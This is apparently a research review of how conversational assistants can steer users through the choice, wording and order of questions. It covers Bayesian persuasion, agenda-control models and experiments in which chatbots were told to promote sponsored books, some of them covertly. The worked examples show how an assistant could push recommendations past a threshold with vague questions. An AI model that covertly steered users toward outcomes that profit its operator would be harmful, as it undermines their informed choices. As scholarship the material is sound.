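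All of this depends on interpreting the user's behaviour correctly. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) points out that what the assistant should infer from an action depends on the human's whole policy, including what she would have done in other circumstances. Suppose a user has noticed that saying yes to comedies once fills her screen with them. She may say no even though she likes a comedy now and then, and a system that takes her answer literally will infer that she dislikes them. *AssistanceZero* notes that earlier research relied on models of humans that can differ significantly from how people really behave.

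These games also assume that the user has preferences that the assistant's questions can't change. Emmons and colleagues treat these preferences, θ, as fixed. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) lets θ vary from round to round, but not in response to earlier rounds. In that model, a user can come to like documentaries over the winter, but not because the assistant kept asking about them. Neither model covers someone who forms a preference while answering, as Slovic thinks people often do when a choice is complex and unfamiliar.

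## What an assistant with its own aims gains by choosing the questions

In an assistance game, the assistant is rewarded when the user is. A company that sells subscriptions or advertising may reward its assistant for something else, and the effect on users' choices can be large. Salvi, Cuevas and Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, found that people chose sponsored books 61.2% of the time with a chatbot and 22.4% with an ordinary search engine. A chatbot can promote a book in many ways, but two economic models isolate what an assistant can gain just by choosing its questions. In one, the user knows what she wants but the system doesn't, and in the other, she is still finding out.

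### How a vague question can double the recommendations

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants to convict every defendant. The judge initially believes there is a 30% chance the defendant is guilty, and she convicts if this rises to at least 50%. The prosecutor must report whatever his investigation finds, but he chooses what to investigate, including which forensic tests to run and what questions to ask an expert witness. The judge knows his motive and updates her beliefs correctly, yet he can still get her to convict 60% of defendants.

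The same calculation applies to an assistant that picks questions to build a user's profile. Suppose 30% of a film service's users want its premium plan. The system recommends the plan whenever the profile gives at least a 50% chance that the user wants it, and the assistant earns a reward for each recommendation. The system also has accurate figures for how often each kind of user says yes to each question, so it interprets the answers correctly.

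The assistant could ask, "Would you pay £10 a month for the premium plan?" or "Would you like to watch films without adverts?" Everyone who wants the plan says yes to the second, vaguer question, but so do some people who would never pay for it, and the result depends on how many of those people there are.

| Question | Yes among users who want the plan | Yes among the rest | Profile after a yes | Users who get the recommendation |
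|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | stays at 30% | 0% |
| Fully revealing | all | none | 100% | 30% |
| Vaguer | all | 3 in 7 | 50% | 60% |
| Too vague | all | 5 in 7 | 37.5% | 0% |

With the vaguer question, 30 of every 100 users say yes and want the plan, and another 30 say yes and don't want it. A yes therefore puts the profile at 50%, and a no puts it at zero. The average is 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 0% = 30%, as it must be when a system updates correctly. But the assistant gets twice as many users over the threshold by moving each of them only just past it.

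All the users tell the truth and none of them changes her mind, so this is a selection effect. It is hard to detect because half of the users with a score of 50% do want the plan, so the profile passes the test of grouping users by score and checking how many in each group have the taste. Everyone who wants the plan also gets the recommendation, so the only errors are recommendations to the 30 users who would rather not have heard about it.

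If a share p of users want the plan and the system recommends it to everyone with a score of at least t, the assistant can get the plan recommended to at most p/t of users, as long as p is below t. The average score over all users is p, and if a larger share scored at least t, the average would exceed p. When p is 30%, raising the threshold from 50% to 75% would reduce the maximum from 60% to 40%, and a threshold of 90% would reduce it to 33%.

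Kamenica and Gentzkow's general method covers any payoff. Let μ be the profile's estimate after the answer and v(μ) the assistant's payoff at that estimate. The assistant chooses questions to

maximise E[v(μ)], subject to E[μ] = the starting estimate

In the example, v is 0 when μ is below 50% and 1 otherwise. The best result is 0.6, the height at μ = 30% of a straight line from a payoff of 0 at μ = 0 to 1 at μ = 50%. For other payoffs, the line is replaced by the lowest curve that never bends upwards and never falls below v.

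The assistant gains from choosing the questions because its payoff jumps at the threshold. If the service instead showed the premium offer on a share of visits equal to the user's score, users would see it on an average of 30% of visits, whatever the assistant asked.

Sometimes the assistant gets the most recommendations by asking nothing. If 60% of users wanted the plan, the system would recommend it to everyone by default, and asking a question could only reduce the number of recommendations. The assistant also has no reason to follow up when users say yes to the vaguer question, because asking those 60 users about the price would leave only 30 recommendations.

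### What the assistant has to know

Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the sender (here, the assistant) can't distort or conceal an answer. They prove that the sender never gains more from other forms of communication, including ones that let it lie. So 60% is the most the assistant can achieve when the system interprets answers correctly. If the system misreads them, as it did with the leading question about documentaries, the assistant can exceed 60%. In practice the assistant may also fall short of 60%, because it needs a question with close to the right answer rates, and there may not be one.

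The assistant also needs to know the threshold. The economist Robertson studies judges who regard a wrongful conviction as much worse than a wrongful acquittal and therefore demand stronger evidence. The prosecutor still gains even when the judge's aversion to wrongful convictions is very strong, but only if the prosecutor doesn't underestimate it. In the premium example, a question designed for a threshold of 50% produces no recommendations if the real threshold is 60%.

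Getting the starting share wrong can do just as much damage. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) considers an inexperienced prosecutor who knows only that the court convicts 40% of defendants. If earlier prosecutors were already using the best possible investigation, only half of those convicts were guilty, and the true share of guilty defendants is 20%. An assistant might likewise see that 40% of past users got the premium recommendation and take this to be the share who wanted the plan. It would then choose a question to which two-thirds of the users who don't want the plan say yes. If the true share is 20%, a yes would raise the profile's probability that a user wants the plan to only 27%, and nobody would get the recommendation. A company with sales records could avoid this mistake.

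An assistant may also ask questions to find out how best to persuade the user. In an extension of the model in *Algorithmic Persuasion Through Simulation* (2023), the sender first makes queries to narrow down what the receiver believes, then decides what to tell her. The paper shows that choosing the best queries is at least as hard as the set cover problem, which has no known fast general solution, so a real assistant would probably have to settle for queries that are good but not optimal.

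### When users add something the assistant did not ask for

Knowing what she wants does not protect a user from the vague question, but giving a fuller answer than "yes" might. Kamenica and Gentzkow discuss a similar case in a footnote, in which an unexpected witness comes forward with evidence that favours the defendant. American law requires the prosecutor to disclose that evidence, even though it hurts his case.

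If half of the 30 users who say yes but don't want the plan add, "But I wouldn't pay for it," the system recommends the plan to 45 users instead of 60. An assistant that expects such remarks can compensate by asking an even vaguer question. If 60 of the 70 users who don't want the plan say yes and half of those object, the other 30 bring the total back to 60 recommendations. If people object equally often whatever the question, the assistant can still reach 60 unless more than four in seven of these users object.

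### Steering a user who is still finding out what she likes

The users in the premium example could have described their wishes exactly if the assistant had asked. *Controlling the Conversation* (Banchio, Liu and Perlroth, 2026) studies a user who can't, because she doesn't yet know what the options are worth to her. She is more like the man choosing his first stroller.

In the model, each question divides the remaining options into groups, as "casual or fine dining?" divides restaurants. The user sees the average value of each group to her and picks the group with the highest average. The assistant then divides that group with another question, and so on until she picks a single item. The assistant knows how much it earns from each item but not how much the user would value it. The user learns the value of an individual item only when the assistant offers it by itself.

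Take a service with four films:

| Film | Value to the user | Payoff to the service |
|---|---|---|
| A, a comedy | 5 | 10 |
| B, a thriller | 2 | 6 |
| C, a musical | 1 | 3 |
| D, a documentary | 8 | 1 |

If the assistant asks, "A or something else?", the user compares A's value of 5 with the average of the other three films, (2 + 1 + 8)/3 = 3.67, and picks A. If it asks, "A or B, against C or D?", she compares the averages of the two groups, 3.5 and 4.5, and picks the second. The assistant then has to offer C against D, and she picks D. Her tastes are the same in both conversations, but she ends up with a different film, and the service earns ten times as much from the first.

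The assistant can't lead her to B or C with any series of questions. When it divides a group of films, at least one part has an average as high as the whole group's, and she always picks the part with the highest average. The average of the remaining films therefore never falls, so she ends up with a film worth at least 4, the average of all four. The assistant can lead her to any such film by offering it alone against the rest.

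A large catalogue full of films she would never choose makes it easier for the assistant to steer her, because "something else" looks worse. If the service adds four films that are worth nothing to her, the overall average falls to 2. "B or something else?" then compares 2 with 2, and since ties in the model go to the platform, she ends up with the thriller.

Banchio and colleagues show that the user never regrets an earlier choice. Until the conversation ends, she always has an option at least as good, on average, as every group she turned down. But she judges those groups by their averages, so she values "something else" at 3.67 and never learns that it included an 8.

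Her choice of A shows only that she values it at least as much as the average of the other films. That is not enough evidence to record comedies as her favourite in a profile, and if the service uses that profile to plan the next conversation, it may never offer her the documentary.

### Why the assistant might choose its first offer at random

The assistant earns the most by leading each user to the most profitable film she could end up choosing. It doesn't know her values, so Banchio and colleagues look for the policy with the best guarantee. For each possible user, they divide what the assistant earns under a policy by what it would have earned if it had known her values. A policy's guarantee is the lowest of these ratios.

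Offering the most profitable film first does badly with some users. Suppose a user values B at 1, D at 3, and A and C at nothing. The average is 1, so the assistant could lead her to B by offering it first, and earn 6. If it instead starts with A, the most profitable film, she turns it down. The average of the remaining three films is 1.33, which is more than B is worth to her, so every further question leads to D. The assistant then earns 1 instead of 6, a ratio of about 0.17.

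No fixed plan has a better guarantee than this. Any plan that doesn't start by offering A alone guarantees only 0.1, because it fails with a user who values A at 1 and D at 3. In general, the best fixed plan guarantees the lowest payoff divided by the second highest, which can be arbitrarily close to zero.

In an article for Bocconi University, Banchio compares this to a waiter who always recommends the most expensive dish first. Some customers take the advice, while others choose for themselves. The waiter would do better to vary his first suggestion, because he doesn't know which kind of customer he is serving.

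The best policy picks its first offer at random, with probabilities that solve a linear program. Number the items from most to least profitable, let πᵢ be the payoff from item i and πₙ the lowest payoff, and let pᵢ be the probability of offering item i first:

maximise γ

subject to pᵢ + (1 − pᵢ) × πₙ/πᵢ ≥ γ for every item i, with Σ pᵢ = 1 and every pᵢ ≥ 0

Each constraint describes a user whom the assistant can lead to item i only by offering it first. The assistant does this with probability pᵢ and earns the full πᵢ. Otherwise the user gets the least profitable item, and the assistant earns only the fraction πₙ/πᵢ of that amount. The program maximizes γ, the expected fraction that the assistant is guaranteed to earn with every such user.

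For the four films, the assistant should offer A first with probability 41.7%, B with 37.0% and C with 21.3%. It never needs to offer D first, because users who turn down everything else end up with D anyway. With the user who values only B and D, the assistant now earns 0.37 × 6 + 0.63 × 1 = 2.85 on average. That is 0.48 of the ideal 6, compared with 0.17 under the fixed order. The ratio is also 0.48 for the corresponding users of A and C.

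Banchio and colleagues prove that the best random policy always guarantees more than 1/(n − 1), where n is the number of items. If the assistant makes k different items its possible first offers, solving the constraints gives

1 − γ = (k − 1) / Σ 1/(1 − πₙ/πᵢ)

where the sum runs over those k items. Each term in the sum is greater than 1, so the right-hand side is less than (k − 1)/k, and γ must be greater than 1/k. The least profitable item never has to be a first offer, so k is at most n − 1. The guarantee gets close to this minimum when all the items except one are equally profitable and the last earns almost nothing by comparison. With four films the minimum is a third, but with a hundred it is about 1%.

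The guarantee depends only on the first offer, so Banchio and colleagues add a rule for later offers. After each refusal, the assistant solves the same program again for the items that remain. Under this rule, the user who values the documentary at 8 gets the comedy about 74% of the time and the documentary 26%. If the assistant always offered A first, she would get the comedy every time. The random policy protects the assistant's earnings, and in this case it also helps the user.

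Seeking a guarantee against the worst possible user is cautious. A company with records of what its customers like could instead aim for the highest average earnings, and might then not need randomness. Banchio and colleagues leave for future work the case of an assistant that learns its users' preferences over time.

Banchio also argues in the article that these results bear on demands for full algorithmic transparency, because a fully predictable algorithm is fragile. In the model, however, it is the platform that suffers from this fragility. A company could publish its probabilities and keep only the random draws secret. The guarantee would still hold for users who behave as the model assumes, because it covers every set of values they might have.

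### Users who would be harder to steer

Banchio and colleagues call their paper a "theoretical exercise" and do not claim that its policies are practical. They did much of the work while all three were at Google Research. They say that platforms should steer conversations only with the utmost care, and they note that the platform could pursue an aim other than profit, such as safety or showing people a range of views. Their results depend on how the user behaves, and small changes in that behaviour can remove much of the assistant's power.

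The user in the model considers only the current question. If she knew what each film was worth to her and could think one step ahead, she would turn down A, because D is the only one of the remaining three films worth at least their average. Every further question would then lead her to D.

*A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978) describes a flying club that had to choose a fleet of aircraft from a few hundred possibilities in a single meeting. Written by club members who had an opportunity to shape the agenda, it reports that in some circumstances it seems possible to control a group's decision through the agenda alone. In *Strategic Voting in Agenda-Controlled Committee Experiments*, Eckel and Holt (1989) had people vote on a fixed series of two-way choices. At first people voted without thinking ahead, but they became more strategic with experience, especially when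 their preferences stayed the same from one meeting to the next. A person using an assistant for the first time may therefore be easier to steer than one who has seen how its questions tend to end.

The comparison with committees is imperfect, because a committee's members disagree. *Agenda Influence and its Implications* (1977) cites work in social choice theory suggesting that no method short of dictatorship reliably combines people's preferences into a consistent choice, so the agenda can affect what a committee chooses. The film user's tastes are perfectly consistent, and the assistant can steer her only because she sees groups of films as averages.

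The assumption that people judge a group by its average may be the weakest. When a waiter asks "fish or something else?", a customer who loves steak probably thinks of steak, not the average quality of the rest of the menu. If the film user judged each group by its best film, she would always pick the group with the documentary, and every series of questions would end at that film. Judging by averages is more plausible for someone who is new to the options and has only a vague impression of each group.

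*Conversational Recommendation* (2021) models a user at the opposite extreme, who has a set of ideal items in mind and agrees to a feature, such as "documentary", only if at least one of them has it. If only one film would satisfy her, the assistant can waste her time but can't talk her into another. If several would, it can still lead her to the most profitable of them. The paper, which is about keeping conversations short, instead points out that some of her ideal items may not be in the catalogue, and her truthful answers may lead the search towards those first.

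The basic model also assumes that the user stays in the conversation until she picks something. Suppose instead that she can watch a film worth 6 to her on another service, and leaves as soon as every group offered looks worse than that. If the assistant asks "A or something else?", the two groups look worth 5 and 3.67 to her, so she leaves. She also leaves if it asks "A or B, against C or D?" She stays only if the assistant offers the documentary by itself or grouped with just the comedy, and either way she ends up with the documentary.

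Banchio and colleagues extend the model to an assistant that doesn't know how good the user's alternative is. This assistant should sometimes show a list, meaning at least three options, at least one of them a single item. For the four films, their program has the assistant show a list 38% of the time. The list can be all four films side by side. The rest of the time, the assistant offers A, B or C against the others. The guarantee falls from 0.48 to 0.38, and users get a better chance of seeing all the films at the start.

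The user can end up much worse off if she can't leave. If the assistant can hide films, and she neither knows about the hidden films nor leaves, its best policy is to show her only A. The assistant then gains nothing from being able to ask questions, because it doesn't need to ask any.

She could also consult a second assistant. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) models a person who talks privately with several AI systems in parallel and might ask them all the same question, then follow up with the most promising one. If two assistants independently used the random policy for the four films, at least one would lead her to the documentary about 45% of the time, and she could compare it with the comedy before choosing. If both always offered the comedy first, she would learn nothing from the second conversation.

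A user's simplest defence is to say "I'd like a documentary" without waiting for a question. Banchio and colleagues' model doesn't allow this, since the user can only pick from the groups on offer and doesn't yet know what she would like. *Bayesian Conversations* (2023) comes closer to an ordinary exchange, in which two parties, each with information the other lacks, take turns to speak, and each message can depend on everything said so far. But the paper analyses what a well-designed conversation could achieve rather than what people would choose to say, so it doesn't show how often a user would speak up in time.

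## Experiments on whether questions change people's answers and preferences

The film user in Banchio and colleagues' model has fixed values, and the assistant can only steer her away from some films. With real people, the way an assistant asks may also change their answers and their later judgments or choices. Experimenters can test for this by randomly assigning people to different questions. Their evidence is strongest on how people answer, and they have much less on what people want afterwards.

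### The starting point of a series of questions

Health economists have run some of the most precise tests, because they often use an adaptive series of questions to find out how people value an illness. In a time trade-off, a person compares ten years with an illness to a shorter life in full health. If she prefers the healthy life, the next question offers fewer healthy years, and if she prefers the life with the illness, it offers more. The series ends when she likes both equally. If she thinks seven healthy years are as good as ten with the illness, the illness gets a value of 0.7, on a scale where full health is 1 and death is 0.

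The series has to start with some offer, which shouldn't affect the result if people know what they want and report it accurately. Augestad, Stavem and colleagues (2016), in *Influenced from the start*, tested this on a Norwegian web panel. They randomly assigned 484 people to eleven starting points, spaced evenly from 0 to 1 on the value scale, and asked each person to value eight health states. Because some people consider certain states worse than death, both lives began with ten extra healthy years that people could trade away. The offers then moved up or down one year at a time, with half-year steps at the end.

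People who started at higher values gave higher values. The researchers left out 73 people whose answers suggested they had misunderstood the task. Among the rest, raising the starting value by 0.1 raised the recorded value by about 0.019, or 0.19 between the lowest and highest starting points. With everyone included, that gap was 0.37.

One way to describe this result is as a weighted average:

recorded value = (1 − γ) × value without any starting point + γ × starting value

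Here γ is the weight of the starting point, about 0.19 after the exclusions. Someone who would otherwise value an illness at 0.5 would report about 0.41 if the offers started at 0, and about 0.60 if they started at 1. Herriges and Shogren used a similar weighted average for surveys that ask whether someone would pay one price and then ask about another. The straight line is only an approximation, because the average value rose from 0.08 in the group that started at 0 to 0.32 in the group that started at 0.7, then stopped rising.

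The exclusions may have hidden part of the effect. The researchers dropped 28% of the people in the two lowest starting groups and only 4% in the two highest. One of their rules removed anyone who valued all eight states at or below death, which people strongly influenced by a starting point of 0 are more likely to do. But some of those people were probably just bored and accepted an early offer to finish the task.

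In a second experiment, another 765 people answered a version of the standard British questionnaire, which begins by comparing the illness with immediate death. For some of them, the researchers changed the first offer to five healthy years. The average value was 0.39 higher with the new starting point when everyone was counted, but only 0.08 higher after the exclusions.

In the main experiment, the starting point had little effect on how people ranked the eight health states, because each person started from the same point every time and all her values moved together. An assistant might use a different starting point for each question. Suppose it asks how much a user would enjoy each genre, starting from its current guess. She values documentaries at 0.6 and comedies at 0.5, but the assistant guesses 0.2 and 0.8. With a weight of 0.19 on the starting point, it would record about 0.52 for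 documentaries and 0.56 for comedies. Her answers would reverse her actual ranking and seem to confirm the assistant's first guess.

The starting point would probably affect answers about films less. Augestad and colleagues cite earlier evidence that the size of the effect depends on how familiar and relevant the subject is to people, and few people have practice in trading years of life. Because the experiment assigned starting points at random, it shows that they changed people's answers. It doesn't show whether they changed lasting preferences, because nobody valued the illnesses again later from a common starting point.

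### The order of the offers

A series of questions can also find a person's point of indifference in different ways. In titration, the offers change in small steps in one direction, for example ten healthy years, then nine, then eight. In a "ping-pong" search, they alternate between high and low values and close in on the middle, for example ten years, then one, then nine, then two.

Lenert, Cher and Goldstein (1998), in *The effect of search procedures on utility elicitations*, randomly assigned paid healthy volunteers to one of two search procedures, using computer programs that were otherwise identical. The volunteers valued life with severe anaemia and an enlarged spleen or with chronic bone pain, both of which can result from Gaucher's disease. Average values were 0.10 to 0.15 higher with titration than with the other procedure.

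The researchers measured each state with both the time trade-off and the standard gamble, which asks what risk of death a person would accept for a cure. The effect of the route added to the difference between the two methods, so values for the same state differed by as much as 0.28.

Differences of this size could affect medical decisions. Curing a condition for ten years is worth two years of full health if the condition is valued at 0.8, and three if it is valued at 0.7. This shift of 0.1 could make the same treatment look 50% more beneficial.

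Lenert and colleagues tested people again in the second and third weeks and still found a difference between the routes, with no sign that the values were converging on a single true one. They concluded that such values are "heavily influenced by, if not created during, the process of elicitation", which is close to Slovic's view that people construct preferences while answering.

This persistence doesn't show that the first interview changed what the volunteers wanted. If they used the same program each week, the program could have affected their answers each time, just as a bathroom scale can read two kilos too high every morning. Giving both groups the same program at the end would rule this out.

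Augestad and colleagues add that it is hard to tell which feature of the routes causes the difference. The routes often start from different offers, and they can make later offers feel like gains or losses. An assistant that narrows down a user's budget by asking about €500, then €450, then €400 might get a different figure from one that asks about €500 and €100 first. A developer who compares budgets collected in these two ways could mistake an effect of the questions for a difference between customers.

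### The wording of a question

In both of these experiments, people had to work out how they felt about an unfamiliar illness. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, removed that uncertainty by teaching people what to value. Participants learned a delivery game with fixed points, then watched pairs of short paths through it and answered one question about each pair. Only the wording of the question differed between the groups:

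- "Which path do you prefer?"
- "Which path has better immediate outcomes?"
- "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

Wording matters because a system that learns from such answers has to assume how people arrive at them. Many systems assume that people pick the path that collects more points, while others assume that people pick the path that departs least from the best possible play. These assumptions can predict different choices, for instance when one path collects a coin but leads away from the destination and the other leads straight to the destination.

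There were nine people in each group. The question about immediate outcomes made answers fit the points rule slightly better than the neutral question did, and the difference was significant at the 5% level. The question about decision-making also moved answers in the intended direction, but by less, and the difference was not significant. The tests compared individual answers, and each person gave many, so the results are probably less certain than the significance levels suggest.

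A follow-up with ten people per group added tunnels that sent the vehicle to a random place. The researchers asked one group, "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to encourage them to consider both the points on the path and where the vehicle ended up. The wording did not have a significant effect of this kind, but it unintentionally moved answers significantly towards the best-play rule. So an assistant that tries to steer a profile by rewording its questions may not be able to predict the result without testing the wording on people.

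Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reworded the questions to improve the data, and this often helped. In the original game, systems that learned from answers to the reworded questions found a near-optimal way to play more often than systems that learned from answers to the neutral question. In the earlier documentary example, the system went wrong because it interpreted the answer to a leading question as if the question had been neutral. Here, the researchers chose wordings that brought people's answers closer to what the system already assumed.

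This design isolates a response effect unusually well because the points stayed the same for everyone, so the groups differed only in how they used them when answering.

In a larger experiment, the same researchers displayed a number beside each path for two groups of people. One group saw the points the path collected, and the other saw how far it departed from the best play. A control group saw neither. Nobody told participants to use the number, but the answers of those who saw one moved significantly towards the rule it measured. Each group had about forty people.

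Recommender systems display numbers too, such as the rating they predict a user will give a film. Cosley and colleagues, and later Adomavicius and colleagues, found that seeing such a prediction shifts people's own ratings towards it. If the system then learns from those ratings, it is partly learning from its own predictions. Hiding the prediction while a user rates the film would avoid this.

### Judgements after a choice

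If a question changes a person's preferences and not just their answer, the change should show up when they judge the same things later. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested a related idea by teaching people to follow one of the two rules in the delivery game, then asking for their preferences in a different game with different points. With ten people per group, training in the points rule carried over to the new game, but training in the best-play rule did not. The experiment shows that a way of judging can carry over from one task to the next, but not that people adopted it as their own, since they may just have kept following instructions.

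Assistants more often ask users to choose between two options. Psychologists' standard experiment for testing whether such a choice changes preferences is the free-choice design. People rate some items, choose between two that they rated about equally, and then rate everything again. Typically the chosen item's rating goes up and the rejected one's goes down, which looks as if choosing changed how much people liked them.

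Keith Chen and Jane Risen objected that this pattern can appear even if people's preferences haven't changed. Suppose a woman's true liking is 6 out of 10 for a thriller and 4 for a musical, but she happens to rate both at 5. The experimenter asks her to choose between them because her ratings are close, and she chooses the thriller because she likes it more. When she rates them again, her rating errors average out to zero, so on average she gives the thriller a 6 and the musical a 4. The gap between her ratings has grown from 0 to 2, though her tastes are the same.

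In general, if v is a person's true liking for an item, then

E[v(chosen) − v(rejected) | equal first ratings] > 0

as long as ratings contain some error and people tend to choose what they like more. Her choice gives information that her first ratings missed, and the second ratings then reflect it.

Hauser and Toubia found a similar problem in conjoint analysis, where a search for evenly matched pairs tends to select pairs that look even because of errors. If an assistant asks a user to choose between items she seems to like equally, then measures her tastes again, her preferences will appear sharper even if the questions had no effect on her.

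One solution is to add a comparison group that rates the items twice and only then chooses. In the example, people in this group would also rate the thriller at 6 and the musical at 4 the second time. If the gap grows by 2 in this group and by 2.5 in the group that chose before the second rating, only the remaining 0.5 can be an effect of choosing.

Another solution is to hide the options, so that people believe they are choosing but can't be guided by their tastes. The experimenter then reveals what they "chose" and asks for new ratings. Tali Sharot and colleagues used this method and still found that people rated an item more highly after picking it. Unlike the original design, these two can establish that choosing changes later judgements. To show a preference change in the sense used here, the researchers would also have to find the difference still present well after the experiment.

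In experiments with unpleasant noises, Hoeffler and Ariely found that making choices led to more stable preferences. This doesn't mean that choosing pushed people towards any particular noise. An assistant could help a user settle on a preference without deciding which one.

### Choices after a conversation

People's later purchases and actions often matter more than their ratings. Marketing researchers have long argued that asking people whether they intend to buy something can make them more likely to buy it, which they call the mere-measurement effect. An experimenter can test this by asking a randomly chosen half of a group about their intentions and comparing what both halves buy. Any difference in purchases would be an effect of the question on behaviour, but it might not be a change in preference, because the question could have reminded people of something they already wanted.

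Experiments with chatbots have found large effects on choice, but those chatbots did much more than ask questions. In an early example, *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (January 2024), Werner, Soraperra and colleagues had 528 people in Britain talk to a GPT-4 shopping assistant for ten minutes. The conversations were about two Haruki Murakami novels, *Norwegian Wood* and *Kafka on the Shore*, and the researchers told the assistant to favour one for half of the participants and the other for the rest. The assistant was not allowed to lie, and participants knew that it acted for a seller who preferred to sell certain books.

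Participants then said which book they would buy. Because each person chose only once, the researchers compared the two groups, and they estimate that 36% of participants would have chosen differently if the assistant had favoured the other book. People also rated the favoured book as 19% more attractive. About 39% did not notice the steering, but those who did were also more likely to pick the favoured book.

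The experiment had no group with a neutral assistant. Werner and colleagues argue that such a group would have fallen between the other two. Even if it had, we wouldn't know how much each kind of steering contributed. The assistant might have been good at steering people towards one of the novels and had almost no effect when it favoured the other.

One of the published conversations shows how a question can help persuade a user. The user's favourite genres were fantasy and crime. *Kafka on the Shore*, which has talking cats and a mystery, suited those tastes better, but the assistant had instructions to promote *Norwegian Wood*. It praised the realism of *Norwegian Wood* and added, "It's always exciting to venture outside our usual genres, don't you think?" The user agreed and said they often read new things. The assistant then recommended *Norwegian Wood*, citing the user's "adventurous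 spirit".

The user may well have answered truthfully, but most readers would probably say yes to that question. The assistant treated the yes as a reason to choose one book over the other, and gave it more weight than the genres the user had named unprompted. The experiment doesn't show how much such questions contributed, because the assistant also praised the favoured book and played down the other, and the researchers didn't vary its questions separately.

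Salvi and colleagues used five newer language models and a much larger catalogue of 5,495 books. Their 2,012 participants were regular e-book readers in the United States, and each picked one book. A random fifth of the books on display were "sponsored". The researchers randomly assigned participants to five conditions in two studies run a few weeks apart.

| Condition | Participants | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in spotting sponsored books |
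|---|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books first | 402 | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 403 | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 404 | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and labels | 400 | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 403 | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Participants named the books they thought were promoted. The last column gives the average share of each participant's named books that really were sponsored, with a score of zero for anyone who noticed no promotion.

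With neutral descriptions, the chatbot raised the share of people choosing a sponsored book by 4.4 percentage points over the search engine, a difference that was not statistically significant. The large increase came when the researchers told the chatbot to persuade. A warning and "Sponsored" labels reduced the effect by 5.7 points, but this reduction was not significant either.

The researchers also looked at how the chatbots described the books. People were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot expressed doubts about the others or described them flatly. Whether the chatbot tailored its description to the user had a smaller but still significant association with choosing a sponsored book. These associations may not be causal, because the models chose their own tactics in response to each user. The analysis didn't consider which questions the chatbot asked.

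To find out whether people valued the book they had picked, Salvi and colleagues let them swap it for a dollar. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant differences between the conditions. The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and offered the swap again. The share keeping the book fell by about 5 percentage points in each of the three persuasion conditions, so roughly one in seven of those who had kept their book now gave it up. Among people who had used the search engine, the share fell by 1.2 points, which was not significant.

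Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that the chatbots created genuine conviction, but people could have made these choices without any change in taste. A catalogue of more than 5,000 books probably contains dozens that a given reader would enjoy about equally, so a chatbot can lead her to one of them without changing how much she likes it. She would then keep it as readily as a book she had found herself. The task took about eleven minutes, so the second offer of a dollar tested whether people kept their choice after learning about the sponsorship, not whether their preference lasted for weeks.

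Both experiments test persuasion in conversation and show that an instruction to persuade changes what people choose. Neither tests the choice of questions by itself, so they can't show how much of the change came from the questions. They also can't show whether the change would last.

### Changing only the questions

In their wording experiments, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues varied only the questions, but participants judged paths in a game, without any conversation. In a conversation, the other things an assistant says can also influence the user. Suppose one version of an assistant asks about price and another asks about comfort. If the first also calls the cheaper shoes "great value", the experimenter can't tell whether the question or the remark affected the user's choice.

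An experiment on questions needs an assistant that can keep the rest of its replies neutral. *Clearing up confusion without biasing the subject* tests something close to this, using a chatbot developed to explain the rules of an economics experiment without influencing anyone's decisions. The project counts open advice as a failure, along with subtler influences such as introducing the words "risk" or "expected value" when the instructions avoid them, because new vocabulary can suggest a way of thinking about the choice.

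Other language models played difficult participants who demanded advice, asked for worked examples or pretended to be confused. Each conversation lasted fifteen turns, and another model judged more than 40,000 replies. About a third of conversations with the smallest chatbot model contained some advice. That share fell to under a tenth with a medium-sized model, and larger models did not reduce it significantly further.

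In the recommended version, about 0.7% of replies contained biased wording. If these slips were independent, about 10% of fifteen-turn conversations would include at least one. Adding more models to check or route the replies mostly made things no better or worse. Requests for worked examples caused the most trouble, because it is hard to give an example without hinting at how to decide.

These tests had no human participants, so they measure how often a chatbot says something that might influence a person, not whether people's answers or preferences change. They suggest that researchers could hold a chatbot's other replies fairly constant while varying its questions.

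### Helping people form a preference

Most of these experiments try to measure or prevent an interviewer's influence. Saracay and colleagues argue that some influence is necessary, because many users don't know enough to answer. Someone buying her first pair of hiking boots may not know that boots come in different widths, or that tread depth affects where she can walk safely. She can't tell an assistant which depth she wants, but she may buy the wrong boots if it never mentions tread.

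They borrow a classification from economics that groups a product's features by what people need to judge them. People can answer a question about a "search" feature, such as price, straight away. For an "experience" feature, such as the style of a collar, they need to see examples. For a "credence" feature, such as whether a sweater contains viscose or lyocell, they need an explanation. The same feature may belong to different groups for different people, depending on what they already know.

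Saracay and colleagues built a benchmark to test assistants on users like this, with simulated shoppers for clothes, films and books. Each shopper has one target item but starts out aware of only a few of its features. The shopper becomes aware of another when the assistant mentions it in the right way, for example by explaining a credence feature. After at most five turns, the assistant recommends five items, and the shopper picks one using only the features it has learned about.

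None of the five language models got the shopper to her target more than 56% of the time in any of the three product areas. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 94.3% when it received the shopper's full preferences at the start, but 27.6% when it had to converse with her. The models searched the catalogue well but were poor at helping shoppers learn what to look for. None of them regularly explained technical features without being asked. GPT-5.2 used a fifth of its questions only to confirm something the shopper had already said.

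When the researchers replaced the item descriptions in the conversation with complete ones from the catalogue, GPT-4.1 mini's success rate rose from 36% to 46%. Its shoppers ended the conversation aware of 61% of their preferences on average, up from 44%. More complete information made a bigger difference for these simulated shoppers than the assistant's search skills.

The evidence from real people is much weaker. The sweater study described earlier had no control group, so some participants might have stated a preference after getting help simply because the researchers asked again. The study therefore can't show that the help changed people's answers or their preferences. It also recruited participants by word of mouth, and most of them were young.

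The benchmark also leaves out the proposal's main risk, which is that an example or explanation could give a shopper a preference she would have been better off without. Every simulated shopper's preferences come from her target item, so an example or explanation can only make her aware of something that already suits her. Saracay and colleagues acknowledge two other simplifications, that a single example or explanation is always enough and that the shopper never changes her mind afterwards.

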